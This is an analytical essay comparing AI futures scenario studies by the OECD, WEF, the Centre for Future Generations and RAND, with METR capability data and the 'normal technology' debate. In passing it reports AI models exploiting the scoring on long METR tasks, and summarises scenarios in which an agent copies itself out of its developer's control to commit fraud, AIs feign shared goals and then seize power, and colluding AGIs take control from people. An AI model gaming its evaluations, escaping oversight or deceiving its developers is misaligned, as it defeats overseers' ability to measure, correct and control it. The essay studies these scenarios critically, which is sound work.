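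The answer is less informative than it may seem, because small changes in the assumptions change the dates by years. Progress Accelerates assumes that the length of task AI can complete keeps doubling, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, a figure the paper calls "relatively arbitrary". At 30%, the scenario would arrive in 2027. At 3% it could arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration in 2037.

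### Progress since October 2025

METR's later measurements can test part of the paper. For each scenario, Hobbs and colleagues estimate the length of the longest software task that AI could complete at least half the time, measured by the time a human expert would need. They start from 137 minutes.

| Scenario | Assumption | Length of software task in mid-2030 |
| - | - | - |
| Progress Stalls | The length doubles once more, then stops growing | 4 hours |
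| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | The length doubles every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month |

The paper counts a month as 43,830 minutes, so its "days" appear to be full 24-hour days. Two days would then be 48 hours of human work, somewhat more than a normal working week, and 24 days would be more than 14 working weeks.

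By the time the paper came out in February 2026, AI had passed the upper limit of the Progress Stalls scenario. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's corrected estimate was that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released that month, could complete tasks that take a person about 12 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reported that recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months.

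On this measure, AI had almost reached the Progress Slows level more than three years early. It was even ahead of Progress Accelerates. Starting from 137 minutes in October 2025, that scenario's formula takes about two years to reach a 40-hour task, but the models took about one. If task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach the Progress Continues figure around the start of 2028.

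*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about METR's previous update, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training AI by rewarding successful attempts) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Doubling every 3.6 months is still about a tenfold increase each year, so the November figures show no slowdown yet.

The measure has problems, however. METR has changed its set of tasks since the OECD's extrapolation. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of the recorded successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, because the AI had exploited the scoring. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier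 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth look more impressive than it was, but it can't explain the recent growth, which lies above that range.

A more serious problem is that the scenarios cover more than software tasks. METR's update also included work that requires judgement. METR's researchers found none of the new AI tests that models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hobbs and colleagues had expected the fastest progress on problems whose answers are easy to check, since developers can train AI on those automatically.

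AI may also perform differently in everyday work than on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

The result is AI that can complete week-long programming tasks but has weak judgement, which none of the OECD's scenarios or variants describes well. The nearest is AI as a Narrow Tool, in which AI improves at coding and mathematics but not much else. But in that variant, systems can't link tasks to reach a larger goal, which a week of software work requires. Even an account limited to capability therefore needs different rates of progress for different skills.

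### What the capability axis leaves open

The OECD's axis passes both parts of the two-step test. Some people would prefer little progress, as the participants in the British workshops did, while a patient waiting for a new treatment might hope for acceleration. The presentation still implies some judgement, because the tables of variants mark higher scores in green and lower ones in red, which readers usually associate with good and bad.

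Because of this neutrality, the scenarios describe AI systems more fully than the societies that use them. Hobbs and colleagues discuss adoption and the concentration of computing power and talent, but mainly as possible causes of faster or slower progress. None of the scenarios specifies who owns the best systems or how many firms rely on them. The scores also don't measure whether AI acts as its operators intend, since a highly capable system could still pursue the wrong goal.

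The paper notes that rapid technical progress could coincide with slow adoption and declining public acceptance, and that a stall in progress could coincide with high investment and broad acceptance. But it doesn't develop these possibilities into separate scenarios. A health ministry deciding how many nurses to train would have to add its own assumptions about how hospitals use AI.

### Why a better model may change little at first

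Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) offers an alternative to utopian and dystopian accounts, which in their view both mistakenly treat AI as something like a separate, highly autonomous species. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool whose effects people and institutions shape over a long period, and which people can and should continue to control. Normal technologies can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet among them.

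"AI as Normal Technology" describes what its authors consider the median outcome, rather than a set of scenarios. It combines a description of current AI, a prediction and a recommendation, and a reader can accept one and reject another. For example, AI could spread slowly and still escape human control once it had spread.

Their argument depends on separating stages that discussions of "AI progress" often merge:

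1. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots.
2. Innovation turns those methods into products and applications.
3. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product.
4. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows, and it may require changes to organisations, habits and laws.

Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming as an example. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is an application. Adoption begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps.

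Each stage has its own limits. Developing an application is slow where mistakes are harmful and simulation is difficult. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to make each version safe before they could collect more data on the road. Much of the knowledge an application needs is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn it separately in each organisation.

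Adoption is slow where decisions have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had previously examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as assessing criminal defendants, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods are harder to check. A tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already recognised the illness.

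Electricity is the main precedent for slow diffusion. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electrification had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little by adding electric power to existing plants. The large gains came when they rebuilt factories around production lines, which also required new ways of organising, hiring and training workers.

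Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, even if AI methods improve very quickly. They also expect people to move to tasks that AI does not yet do, partly because automated work becomes cheap and loses value.

If AI's benefits and harms come mainly from deployment, governments and organisations can intervene when it enters hospitals, banks or power grids. "AI as Normal Technology" therefore recommends reducing uncertainty about AI and building resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm. It opposes drastic measures that assume superintelligence will be hard to control. It argues that if AI turns out to be normal, those measures would make things much worse, and AI's likely harms would resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality.

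*AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that gradual effects would not make AI normal, because effects that arrive gradually at first may still lead somewhere that earlier technologies did not. This is a fair objection to the word "normal", but it does not refute the prediction that AI will spread slowly.

### Who has to adopt AI for it to matter

A more direct reply came from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying prediction tools, but that the boldest users will determine the pace. While hospitals deliberated, their doctors began consulting chatbots on their own. The reply cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another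 in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

These surveys show that people can bypass slow institutions. They provide less evidence about what Narayanan and Kapoor call consequential decisions, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still chooses the treatment. The AI Futures Project answers that time spent using AI is a poor measure of its influence. For example, a government official could obtain a country's tariff rates from a chatbot in a single session.

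Most of its argument concerns only adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products. If AI speeds up their research, capability could rise very quickly even if most firms have not yet changed anything, and the resulting systems could then help to remove other obstacles.

The two sides also disagree about whether learning from the real world must be slow. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It concludes that self-driving cars took decades because current AI needs far more data than people do, and that future AI may not need so much. The comparison shows that learning to drive doesn't have to take two decades, but it leaves open whether AI will soon learn as efficiently as a teenager and whether regulators would accept a car after so little practice.

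*Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the dispute, contrasts AI 2027, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, with Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which progress depends on repeated exchange between research and practical use.

### What the two sides agree on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, is a joint statement by the two essayists, three of AI 2027's authors, and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who had brought them together. It followed a workshop where several of them had tried and failed to find strong disagreements about the near term.

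The statement uses "strong AGI" for systems that learn, adapt and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that it would not be one if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. They also agree that AI could soon match experts on most existing tests and still be unable to book a flight reliably even in 2029.

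They also share several policy views. Neither side would give current AI autonomous control of critical systems, and both want independent audits and better technical knowledge within governments. Both think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, and that a rapid, secret increase in capability would be dangerous. This much agreement would surprise readers who see one side as optimists and the other as pessimists.

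The remaining disagreements are mostly factual. They concern three uncertainties:

- **Where progress comes from.** The AI 2027 authors think AI companies can reach strong AGI by automating their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would require long experience of the real world.
- **What tests measure.** Both sides accept that good test scores do not guarantee useful work, but they disagree about how large the gap is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.
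- **Whether control can work without alignment.** Alignment means training AI to act in line with human values and expectations. Both sides consider it unsolved and want other safeguards as well. The AI 2027 authors expect those safeguards to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

Evidence on the first of these has since favoured the AI Futures Project. The central estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is that capability was advancing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR attributed most of the increase to AI and found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't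 fully check the reasoning.

A doubling does not settle the dispute, because both sides expected automation to speed up research before strong AGI, though not dramatically. They expected the parts that AI could not do to hold back the rest. The failures in METR's November tests suggest that judgement might be one such part. The evidence on the second uncertainty is more favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor, because OpenAI's and Google's internal figures are far below the test results.

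### Numbers of users and depth of use

Whether AI is spreading quickly depends on what one counts. By number of users, it has spread faster than the personal computer did. According to a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, in August 2024 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text or images. That was within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers had reached only 20% within three years of theirs.

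Yet the same survey implied that AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Split equally among two fifths of workers, that would be between half an hour and three and a half hours each in a 40-hour week. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour of AI-assisted work produced about a quarter more than an ordinary hour. Computers were also a large expense for buyers in the 1980s, while anyone with a browser can try a chatbot.

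GO-Science's figure of around one in four firms using AI in 2026 is consistent with a slow spread, but it too counts users, so a firm that uses AI to tidy up emails counts the same as one that lets it run customer service. GO-Science's adoption axis cannot separate these cases either, because it puts breadth of use and autonomy on the same scale.

Job losses have so far been uneven. Narayanan and Kapoor report substantial losses among copywriters and translators, but say that studies of professionals using AI in realistic conditions generally find modest benefits, with AI assisting people more than replacing them. Translation fits their theory because language models made translation products easy to develop. If the theory is right, other occupations should change early if products are easy to build and errors are easy to correct, and late if one error can injure someone.

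The case for slow diffusion is therefore strongest for the economy as a whole and weakest for AI companies, whose researchers already use AI deeply enough for METR to detect an effect on the pace of progress. A single axis from slow to fast diffusion cannot represent a world in which a few laboratories and government departments depend on AI while most employers barely use it. A scenario writer would need to specify who adopts AI as well as how quickly, and who adopts it also affects the concentration of power.

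### The World Economic Forum's four futures for jobs

In January 2026, the World Economic Forum published *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy*, which looks ahead to 2030. Unlike the OECD, it considers a condition of society alongside the speed of AI, with one axis for how fast AI advances and another for how ready the workforce is for it.

| | Widespread readiness | Limited readiness |
| - | - | - |
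| **Exponential AI advances** | Supercharged Progress | The Age of Displacement |
| **Incremental AI advances** | Co-Pilot Economy | Stalled Progress |

The first axis is structural, like the OECD's. The second, readiness, fails the test of preference because hardly anyone would choose an unprepared workforce. The word "readiness" already favours one end of the axis, since being ready means having what the situation requires. The names make this preference even clearer, because for each speed of AI, the less ready workforce has the less attractive name.

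The Forum's "Stalled Progress" scenario can be confused with the OECD's "Progress Stalls". In the OECD's scenario, AI capabilities stop improving, while in the Forum's, AI still advances slowly but workers lack the skills to benefit from it.

Readiness is a legitimate subject for a business audience, since employers and governments can improve skills. But it does not determine what happens to jobs. A firm with highly trained staff can still replace them if AI is cheaper, as many firms do in GO-Science's Transformation Economy scenario.

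A more neutral axis would describe what workers and employers do. At one end, most people might retrain for several weeks a year and change occupations often. At the other, they might stay in familiar jobs while employers adapt AI to existing skills. Some workers would prefer the first for its opportunities, and others the second for its stability. Either could happen whether AI progresses quickly or slowly.

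## The Centre for Future Generations: speed and concentration, with two endings each

The World Economic Forum combined a structural axis with one that had a preferred end. The Centre for Future Generations, an independent Brussels group that advises decision-makers on new technology, chose two structural axes, speed and concentration. Its *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios to help policymakers, especially European ones, test their plans. Each scenario has two endings, which contain most of the judgement about what is good or bad.

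### Five scenarios on the grid

The first axis is speed. At the fast end, AI automates AI research, and capability grows rapidly towards autonomous agents that can do almost any work on a computer. At the gradual end, progress levels off and companies settle for narrower systems. The second axis is whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop the most advanced AI. People can reasonably prefer either end of each axis.

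Özcan and colleagues describe the positions on their own chart as approximate. The storylines suggest this arrangement:

| | Centralised | Spread across competitors |
| - | - | - |
| **Fast** | Diplomacy | Arms Race, Take-off |
| **Gradual** | Big AI | Plateau |

In Plateau, developers run short of good training data, and small, cheap models spread instead. In Big AI, five American companies sell capable agents and displace open models. In Diplomacy, an agent called Nova copies itself out of its developer's control and makes about $140,000, mainly through fraud and theft. The accident frightens governments into cooperating. In Arms Race, the United States and China each pool their companies' work in state projects. In Take-off, an American company and a Chinese one automate their research until AI runs entire organisations.

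The scenarios fill every quadrant only if "centralised" is read loosely, and the quadrant for fast progress among competitors has two. In Big AI, three firms are level and two are close behind. In Diplomacy, American and Chinese companies remain rivals under shared rules. Arms Race is also hard to place, because control is tight within each country but divided between the two. If "centralised" means a single dominant actor, as the definition states, both centralised quadrants are empty, and no core scenario has one company or government pulling far ahead of everyone else.

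The scenarios are easier to rank by speed, because the Centre for Future Generations gave each one an initial growth rate for the computing power used in the largest training run: 2.5 times a year in Plateau, 3 in Big AI, 3.25 in Diplomacy and Arms Race, and 3.5 in Take-off.

### The nine questions behind the axes

The two axes simplify a larger framework. The team began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, although its published lists name only 22. It set aside those that it considered mainly causes or consequences of the others. Nine yes-or-no questions remained:

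- Can AI agents reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps?
- Can AI make AI research at least three times faster?
- Do safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does anyone know how to keep AI to its developer's goals once people can no longer check its work?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
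- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors?
- Can anyone download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations?
- Have the American and Chinese governments both launched big projects to win a decisive advantage through AI?
- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, agreed binding limits on development?

Nine such questions give 512 combinations. The team used morphological analysis, as GO-Science did in 2023, but with a broader filter, removing combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. It grouped the rest into about ten storylines, revised these after comments from outside experts, and gave no probabilities.

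The team published four examples of combinations it removed. If one developer is a year ahead of everyone, the American lead over China can hardly be narrow, so the team removed that combination except where a treaty coordinates development. It removed an arms race without automated research because governments would probably not treat slower AI as a security priority. It also removed unsolved alignment without automated research, because unsolved alignment matters less there. These three exclusions rest on logic, likelihood or danger. The team accepted that the fourth combination, powerful open models without large-scale misuse, could happen, but left it out because it considered misuse more relevant to policymakers. A minister deciding whether to restrict open models needs to see the case without large-scale misuse as well as the case with it.

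These four exclusions alone would leave 210 of the 512 combinations, so most of the remaining reduction depended on judgements the team did not list.

The team also dropped the speed of adoption as a separate variable, treating it as a consequence of capability, competition and safety. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption has limits of its own. In the storylines, very capable AI stays out of general use only where companies or governments hold it back, never because most hospitals and firms are slow to reorganise.

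### Ten endings, five different pairs

| Scenario | Ending A | Ending B | Main difference | The pair |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Plateau | A bright winter: AI becomes a cheap, ordinary tool | Decentralised mayhem: criminals use open agents for mass hacking | Whether a huge training run succeeds and an open model's safeguards fail | Good and bad |
| Big AI | The agent economy: modest growth, while many office workers struggle | Silicon blackmail: American firms suspend services in Europe | Whether Europe has a competitive supplier | Mixed, and bad for Europe |
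| Diplomacy | Licensed utopia: a treaty, rapid growth and a few licensed firms | Unstable pause: safety research lags and rivalry returns | Whether researchers can detect deception by AI | Mostly good, and unresolved |
| Arms Race | Hot war: largely automated fighting over Taiwan | Multipolar world: a nuclear standoff, then three wary blocs | Whether China invades or blockades, and whether the US makes concessions | Two bad endings, one far worse |
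| Take-off | The cognitive revolution: abundance, but people no longer steer events | Loss of control: AIs seize power and humanity dwindles | Whether the AIs' apparent goals are their real ones | Mixed and bad |

Only Plateau has one clearly good ending and one clearly bad one, though Diplomacy comes close. Whether an ending is good also depends on who is judging. American shareholders do well in Silicon blackmail. In Multipolar world, the EU gains its own advanced AI because it helps to enforce the truce. Someone who cares most about self-government might call both Take-off endings bad, because even in The cognitive revolution, AIs keep people healthy and rich but no longer act only in people's interest.

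The two Arms Race endings came from a disagreement about facts. The team had assumed that state-backed competition would lead to open conflict. Reviewers suggested that the two powers might instead settle into a long standoff, so the team wrote both endings.

### A bright winter and Decentralised mayhem

The two Plateau endings share a history up to mid-2027. More computing power brings ever smaller gains. AI agents learn by trial and error on tasks that software can grade, but each field needs its own grading software, and the agents often trick it. Investors lose interest. A fictional company, FrontierAI, then bets on one last training run, using five times more computing power than any public model.

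In *A bright winter*, the run disappoints. AI shares collapse and many start-ups close, but people keep their coding assistants and research tools, and open alternatives hold prices down. Doctors learn to check AI's recommendations. Cybercrime rises, but large companies and essential services have good defences. By 2029, people increasingly see AI as just another tool.

In Decentralised mayhem, the run succeeds, and the new system works reliably for much longer. Rivals hire FrontierAI's researchers and learn how it was done. Four months later another invented company, OmniAI, releases an open model of similar ability. It withholds the software that turns the model into an agent, but enthusiasts soon write their own. OmniAI also adds safeguards meant to survive retraining, which a research group removes in December 2027 without weakening the model. OmniAI urges the world to upgrade its security,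 but few listen. Criminals then attack retailers, logistics networks and local governments, and small firms have to buy protection from the makers of closed models.

At least four things change between the two storylines: how capable the best system is, whether a company releases something similar, whether its safeguards hold, and whether smaller organisations have defences. The storylines therefore don't show that AI's failure is good for society and its success is bad, though a reader could conclude this. They also leave out what happens if the run succeeds but OmniAI keeps its model closed, or if hackers strip the model's safeguards after small firms have heeded the warning. Either case would be more useful to a government deciding which precaution to pay for.

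Decentralised mayhem also fits poorly under its heading, Plateau. That scenario assumes capability has hit a hard ceiling, but this ending begins when a company breaks through it.

### The agent economy and Silicon blackmail

Both Big AI endings begin in early 2027 with five dominant American firms, Chinese companies more than a year behind, and a US government that wants to restrict large open models after a series of deepfake scandals. AI is slightly less capable in Silicon blackmail, where the firms care more about selling products than about research.

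In "The agent economy", the US in effect bans the open release of large models, and the EU responds by requiring all publicly funded models to be open. Europe's first very large AI computing centre is almost ready, and a European company, NimbusAI, uses European computing power to train a model that competes with the best American ones on most popular tasks. One American firm leaves the EU and four stay. By late 2028, many rich economies are growing a little faster. Small businesses that use agents flourish, while many office workers struggle.

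In Silicon blackmail, the American order goes further, barring cloud providers from hosting the training of large open models, claiming legal force abroad, and threatening tighter controls on chip exports. The European Commission responds with surprise audits and heavier penalties. Two firms suspend their European operations, and the other three lobby for weaker rules and hint that they will do the same. Brussels refuses to give way, the firms begin to pause their services, and Europe has no good substitute.

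The most important difference is whether Europe has another supplier. This difference is structural and falls on the study's own concentration axis, since AI is less concentrated in The agent economy. That ending also comes close to the combination the team meant to leave out, because its open agents are only slightly worse than the best and there is no wave of large-scale misuse.

A Brussels official would still find it hard to choose a policy from this pair. In one ending, Europe invests and opens its models. In the other, it steps up enforcement, but the American order is also harsher, so the official cannot tell whether strict enforcement provoked the firms or Europe would have lost its services anyway. The storylines also don't explain why NimbusAI succeeds when, a few pages earlier, European governments were still quarrelling over where to build the computing centres.

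### Whether forks help planners

Unlike a simple grid, a scenario with two endings stops readers from assuming that concentrated AI must be bad or that slow progress must be safe. The endings' shared history also draws attention to the decisions that lead to each one, such as whether Washington makes concessions during a blockade.

Of the scenarios, Take-off has the clearest split between its two endings. One brings abundance and the other a seizure of power, depending on whether the AIs only pretended to share human goals. The team gives both endings the same score for automated research from 2029, so that measure cannot explain the difference. The storylines separate in 2030, when a government has little left to decide. The useful decision comes more than two years earlier, when FrontierAI's executives dismiss researchers who suspect that the systems are pretending.

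The other forks change several facts at once. The AI Futures Project avoided this when it wrote a variant of its AI 2027 scenario. The project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* explains that the variant keeps the original timeline because "changing too many independent variables at once would muddy the analysis". The Centre could similarly add a third Plateau ending in which only the safeguards hold.

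Paired endings are also easy to retell as good and bad. *Advanced AI Futures* (Wolf, 2025), a short online summary, attributes them to "optimistic or pessimistic conditions". It describes The agent economy as a world where AI assistants boost productivity, and omits the office workers who lose out. This is only one retelling, but it shows how easily a summary can lose the scenarios' structural detail.

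*AI Preparedness*, a follow-up report from the Centre by Janků, Bogerd and colleagues, selects twenty policy options intended to work across all five scenarios. Testing the options against all ten endings would be stricter, because an option can suit a scenario in general and still do badly in one of its endings. For example, requiring publicly funded models to be open gives Europeans an alternative in The agent economy, but could add to the danger in Decentralised mayhem.

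### Concentrated power and "business as usual"

*The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, warns that those who control models, chips and data centres could gain disproportionate influence over economies and governments. It considers the EU especially exposed, as Silicon blackmail illustrates, because most advanced AI comes from elsewhere and technology companies have already threatened to withdraw services as a bargaining tactic.

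According to the same analysis, a government leader could have AI workers built to be loyal to one person. Human soldiers and officials can refuse orders, so using such workers instead might make a coup possible even in an established democracy. None of the ten endings includes such a coup, and the only seizure of power in them is by the AIs themselves.

The conclusion about business as usual is less secure. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* calls futures without disruption "unlikely", on the grounds that existing AI could transform society if people used it widely. The Centre's press release, *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, makes the stronger claim that the study demonstrates major change across all the scenarios. But the team chose the scenarios partly to provoke thought, so the presence of major change in all of them is weak evidence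 about which futures are possible.

The better evidence comes from outside the storylines. For example, Hollywood writers and actors have gone on strike, and some employers have stopped hiring for work AI can do. But this evidence doesn't show how fast change will come. The Centre for Future Generations itself cites official figures showing that only 13.5% of EU enterprises used AI in early 2024. Whether existing AI transforms society depends on adoption, which the team removed from its framework. The scenario "A bright winter", with its slow change and time to adapt, is also closer to business as usual than the press release suggests.

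### The storylines' dates and the events of 2026

The team stopped adding new developments in April 2025. The Centre later kept the scenarios under review, according to a July 2026 grant report on Manifund's *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*. The original storylines are not forecasts, so a wrong date does not discredit them, but their dates help to show whether 2026 was closer to the fast or slow end of the speed axis.

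Actual AI progress did not resemble the Plateau scenario, in which progress has levelled off by late 2026. GO-Science found in June that AI already worked with high autonomy and outperformed experts in some fields, and METR's November measurements showed no slowdown. The Big AI scenario was also too slow. In it, agents manage projects lasting several hours by the end of 2027, but AI had already passed that length on METR's software tasks in February 2026.

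Take-off is the closest match. In that storyline, AI makes overall progress at the leading American companies 1.5 times faster by mid-2026, and research at the two leading companies runs at three times its earlier pace by late 2027. METR's October estimate for Anthropic, about twice the earlier pace, falls between those figures. The comparison is rough because the starting points differ and METR studied only one company.

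The Plateau scenario's assumption about how AI learns has held up better than the scenario's dates. AI still learns best where software can check the answer, and it sometimes cheats on the check, as it did on some of METR's longest tasks. Progress has been fast despite this weakness.

The evidence on the speed of AI progress does not show who will control advanced AI. The Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off scenarios all assume fast progress, and most of the events that distinguish them happen after 2026.

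## RAND's eight futures: who develops AGI, and which country gains

In July 2025, RAND, where Herman Kahn introduced scenarios in the 1950s, published a set of scenarios about who will control advanced AI. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) varies how many actors develop AGI and which countries gain power from it. The paper defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can, and assumes that AGI is possible and will transform the world.

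An earlier RAND paper helps explain the focus on countries. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) argued that nations could rise or fall depending on how they harness and manage AI, whether or not AI threatens humanity's survival.

### From "Governance Wins" to national power

The team began with published research on AI, security and geopolitics. Because they found little theory on the subject, they also read statements by companies, journalists and technologists. They then drafted scenarios and tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers.

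The drafts used an axis that labeled futures as good or bad. Under "Governance Wins", people either kept AGI in check and science flourished, or halted its development because the risks seemed too great. Under "Governance Loses", AGI escaped any feasible governance, one country or alliance dominated and left the others out, or nonstate groups used AGI while states weakened.

The experts were generally reluctant to reduce the outcome to the United States "winning" or "losing", and expected very mixed effects. They also repeatedly raised centralisation, meaning how few actors develop AGI. The final grid therefore combines two degrees of centralisation with four geopolitical outcomes.

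In the drafts, domination by any single country counted as a failure of governance. After this change, that world appears twice in the final grid, once with the United States in charge and once with China, and the American version counts as a gain.

### The eight scenarios

| Scenario | Who develops AGI | Outcome | How it happens |
| - | - | - | - |
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several actors | The US gains | The US and its allies adopt AGI quickly and deny rivals advanced chips, while defences keep pace with attacks |
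| Cold War 2 | Several actors | US adversaries gain | China builds AGI roughly equal to America's, which ends the clear American lead |
| The Wild Frontier | Several actors | Both lose power | AGI is cheap and spreads widely, and states struggle against the many groups that use it |
| The Corked Bottle | Several actors | Development halts | A serious AI accident leads to a treaty that restricts development |
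| The New '90s | One actor | The US gains | The US government directs development with American companies, and other countries fall more than a year behind |
| Authoritarian Advantage | One actor | US adversaries gain | AGI strengthens surveillance and central control in China, while unemployment and unrest weaken the US |
| The AGI Coup | One actor | Both lose power | AGIs that companies built in haste work together and take control from people |
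| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One actor | Development halts | China fears falling behind for good and risks war, perhaps over Taiwan |

After each storyline, Pavel and colleagues set out what would have to be true for it to happen. They took the idea from assumption-based planning, an older RAND method in which planners identify the assumptions behind a plan and watch for signs that one of them is failing. These conditions serve the same purpose as the three miracles in Wack's oil scenario.

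GO-Science and the Centre for Future Generations each chose a few scenarios from a larger set of combinations. RAND's grid has only eight cells, and Pavel and colleagues wrote a scenario for every one. They also considered a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain power over the rest of the world, but gave it no column because such gains tend to favour one side. For Brazil or Indonesia, however, the fact that both superpowers are much stronger may matter more than which of them is slightly ahead.

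Some scenarios also fit their cells badly:

- In The Corked Bottle, the United States and China secretly break the treaty and keep funding AGI, so development only slows.
- The storyline of Mushroom Cloud Computing stops at the danger of war and never explains how development halts.
- The AGI Coup has several companies racing one another, although its row is for a single leading actor.
- In Authoritarian Advantage, China benefits from its lead in commercial use and in integrating AGI into society, which concerns adoption more than development.

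Pavel and colleagues call centralisation perhaps the most crucial factor in AGI development. The interviews support this claim, since experts regularly raised centralisation, but the grid of eight futures can't support it. All four outcomes appear in both rows, so knowing only that one actor leads doesn't rule any of them out.

The scenarios differ more clearly in their assumptions. AGI is expensive in Cold War 2 and cheap in The Wild Frontier. Attack and defence are balanced in the democratic coalition scenario, but attackers have the advantage in The New '90s, so the US government takes direct control. People can control AGI in The New '90s but not in The AGI Coup. In Authoritarian Advantage, AGI suits dictators, partly because a loyal and truthful machine could give them the advice that frightened subordinates withhold.

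Each of these four assumptions could be an axis, and together with centralisation they would give 32 combinations. RAND leaves out, for example, a world where AGI suits authoritarian rule but the United States develops it first. American officials would then have a technological lead and a strong temptation to use it against their own citizens.

### An axis that names the winner

Centralisation passes the two-step test, as "one developer or many" did. RAND's interviewees saw risks in both highly centralised and highly decentralised development. Governments can influence the degree of centralisation, for example by controlling chip exports or choosing how many developers to fund.

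The outcome axis is harder to classify. "Empowers the United States" is a factual description, and for an international audience it leaves open whether the outcome is good, since informed people in Washington and Beijing would want different columns. For the American officials who are the main audience, though, it comes close to calling the outcome good. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge this when they call the democratic coalition scenario a "positive outcome (from a U.S. perspective)". In The New '90s, the United States decides who may use the most advanced AGI and how to share its benefits, which Beijing would have good reason to regard as a disaster.

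Stating the standpoint openly makes the scenarios easier to reuse, because a Chinese planner can keep the descriptions and reverse the preferences. The columns still measure only relative national power and don't show whether people in either country are richer, safer or freer than before.

### Cold War 2 from four standpoints

RAND counts its Cold War 2 scenario as a gain for America's adversaries, even though the United States has AGI and remains roughly China's equal. Each country tries and fails to deny the other the means to develop AGI. Both countries deploy autonomous drones, submarines and cyber weapons, and they confront each other over Taiwan and the South China Sea. They also try to lock other countries into their systems, and they barely coordinate on safety.

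In Cold War 2, the US government has lost its clear economic and military lead despite trying to protect it. It would still much prefer this world to Authoritarian Advantage, where problems at home force it to retreat from international affairs. Officials who care mainly about national income might even call Cold War 2 a success if AGI made the economy grow quickly.

The Chinese government has caught up despite American restrictions, and gains influence over countries that depend on its technology. It also faces a greater risk of war near its coast, where a misjudgement involving autonomous weapons could start the fighting. Leaders who want prestige may be pleased, while those who put stability first may prefer a treaty that both sides keep.

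Middle powers appear in the storyline mainly as places where the two powers compete. A government courted by both could obtain investment from each, and probably better terms than a single dominant supplier would offer. It would lose much of that bargaining power once its hospitals, banks and army relied on one side's AGI. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, expect AGI to intensify coercion among nations and find that Europe has only limited leverage in the AI supply chain. A European official would want to know whether Europe could change suppliers and whether it makes anything that both powers need, neither of which can be learned from the grid. For a country with its own claims in the South China Sea, the danger of war might outweigh any investment.

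Ordinary citizens learn the least from this scenario. AGI transforms American and Chinese society, and people in both countries face the risk of war and of accidents that better coordination might have prevented. But the storyline doesn't cover wages, prices or jobs, so a nurse in Ohio or Chengdu can't tell whether she would still have work.

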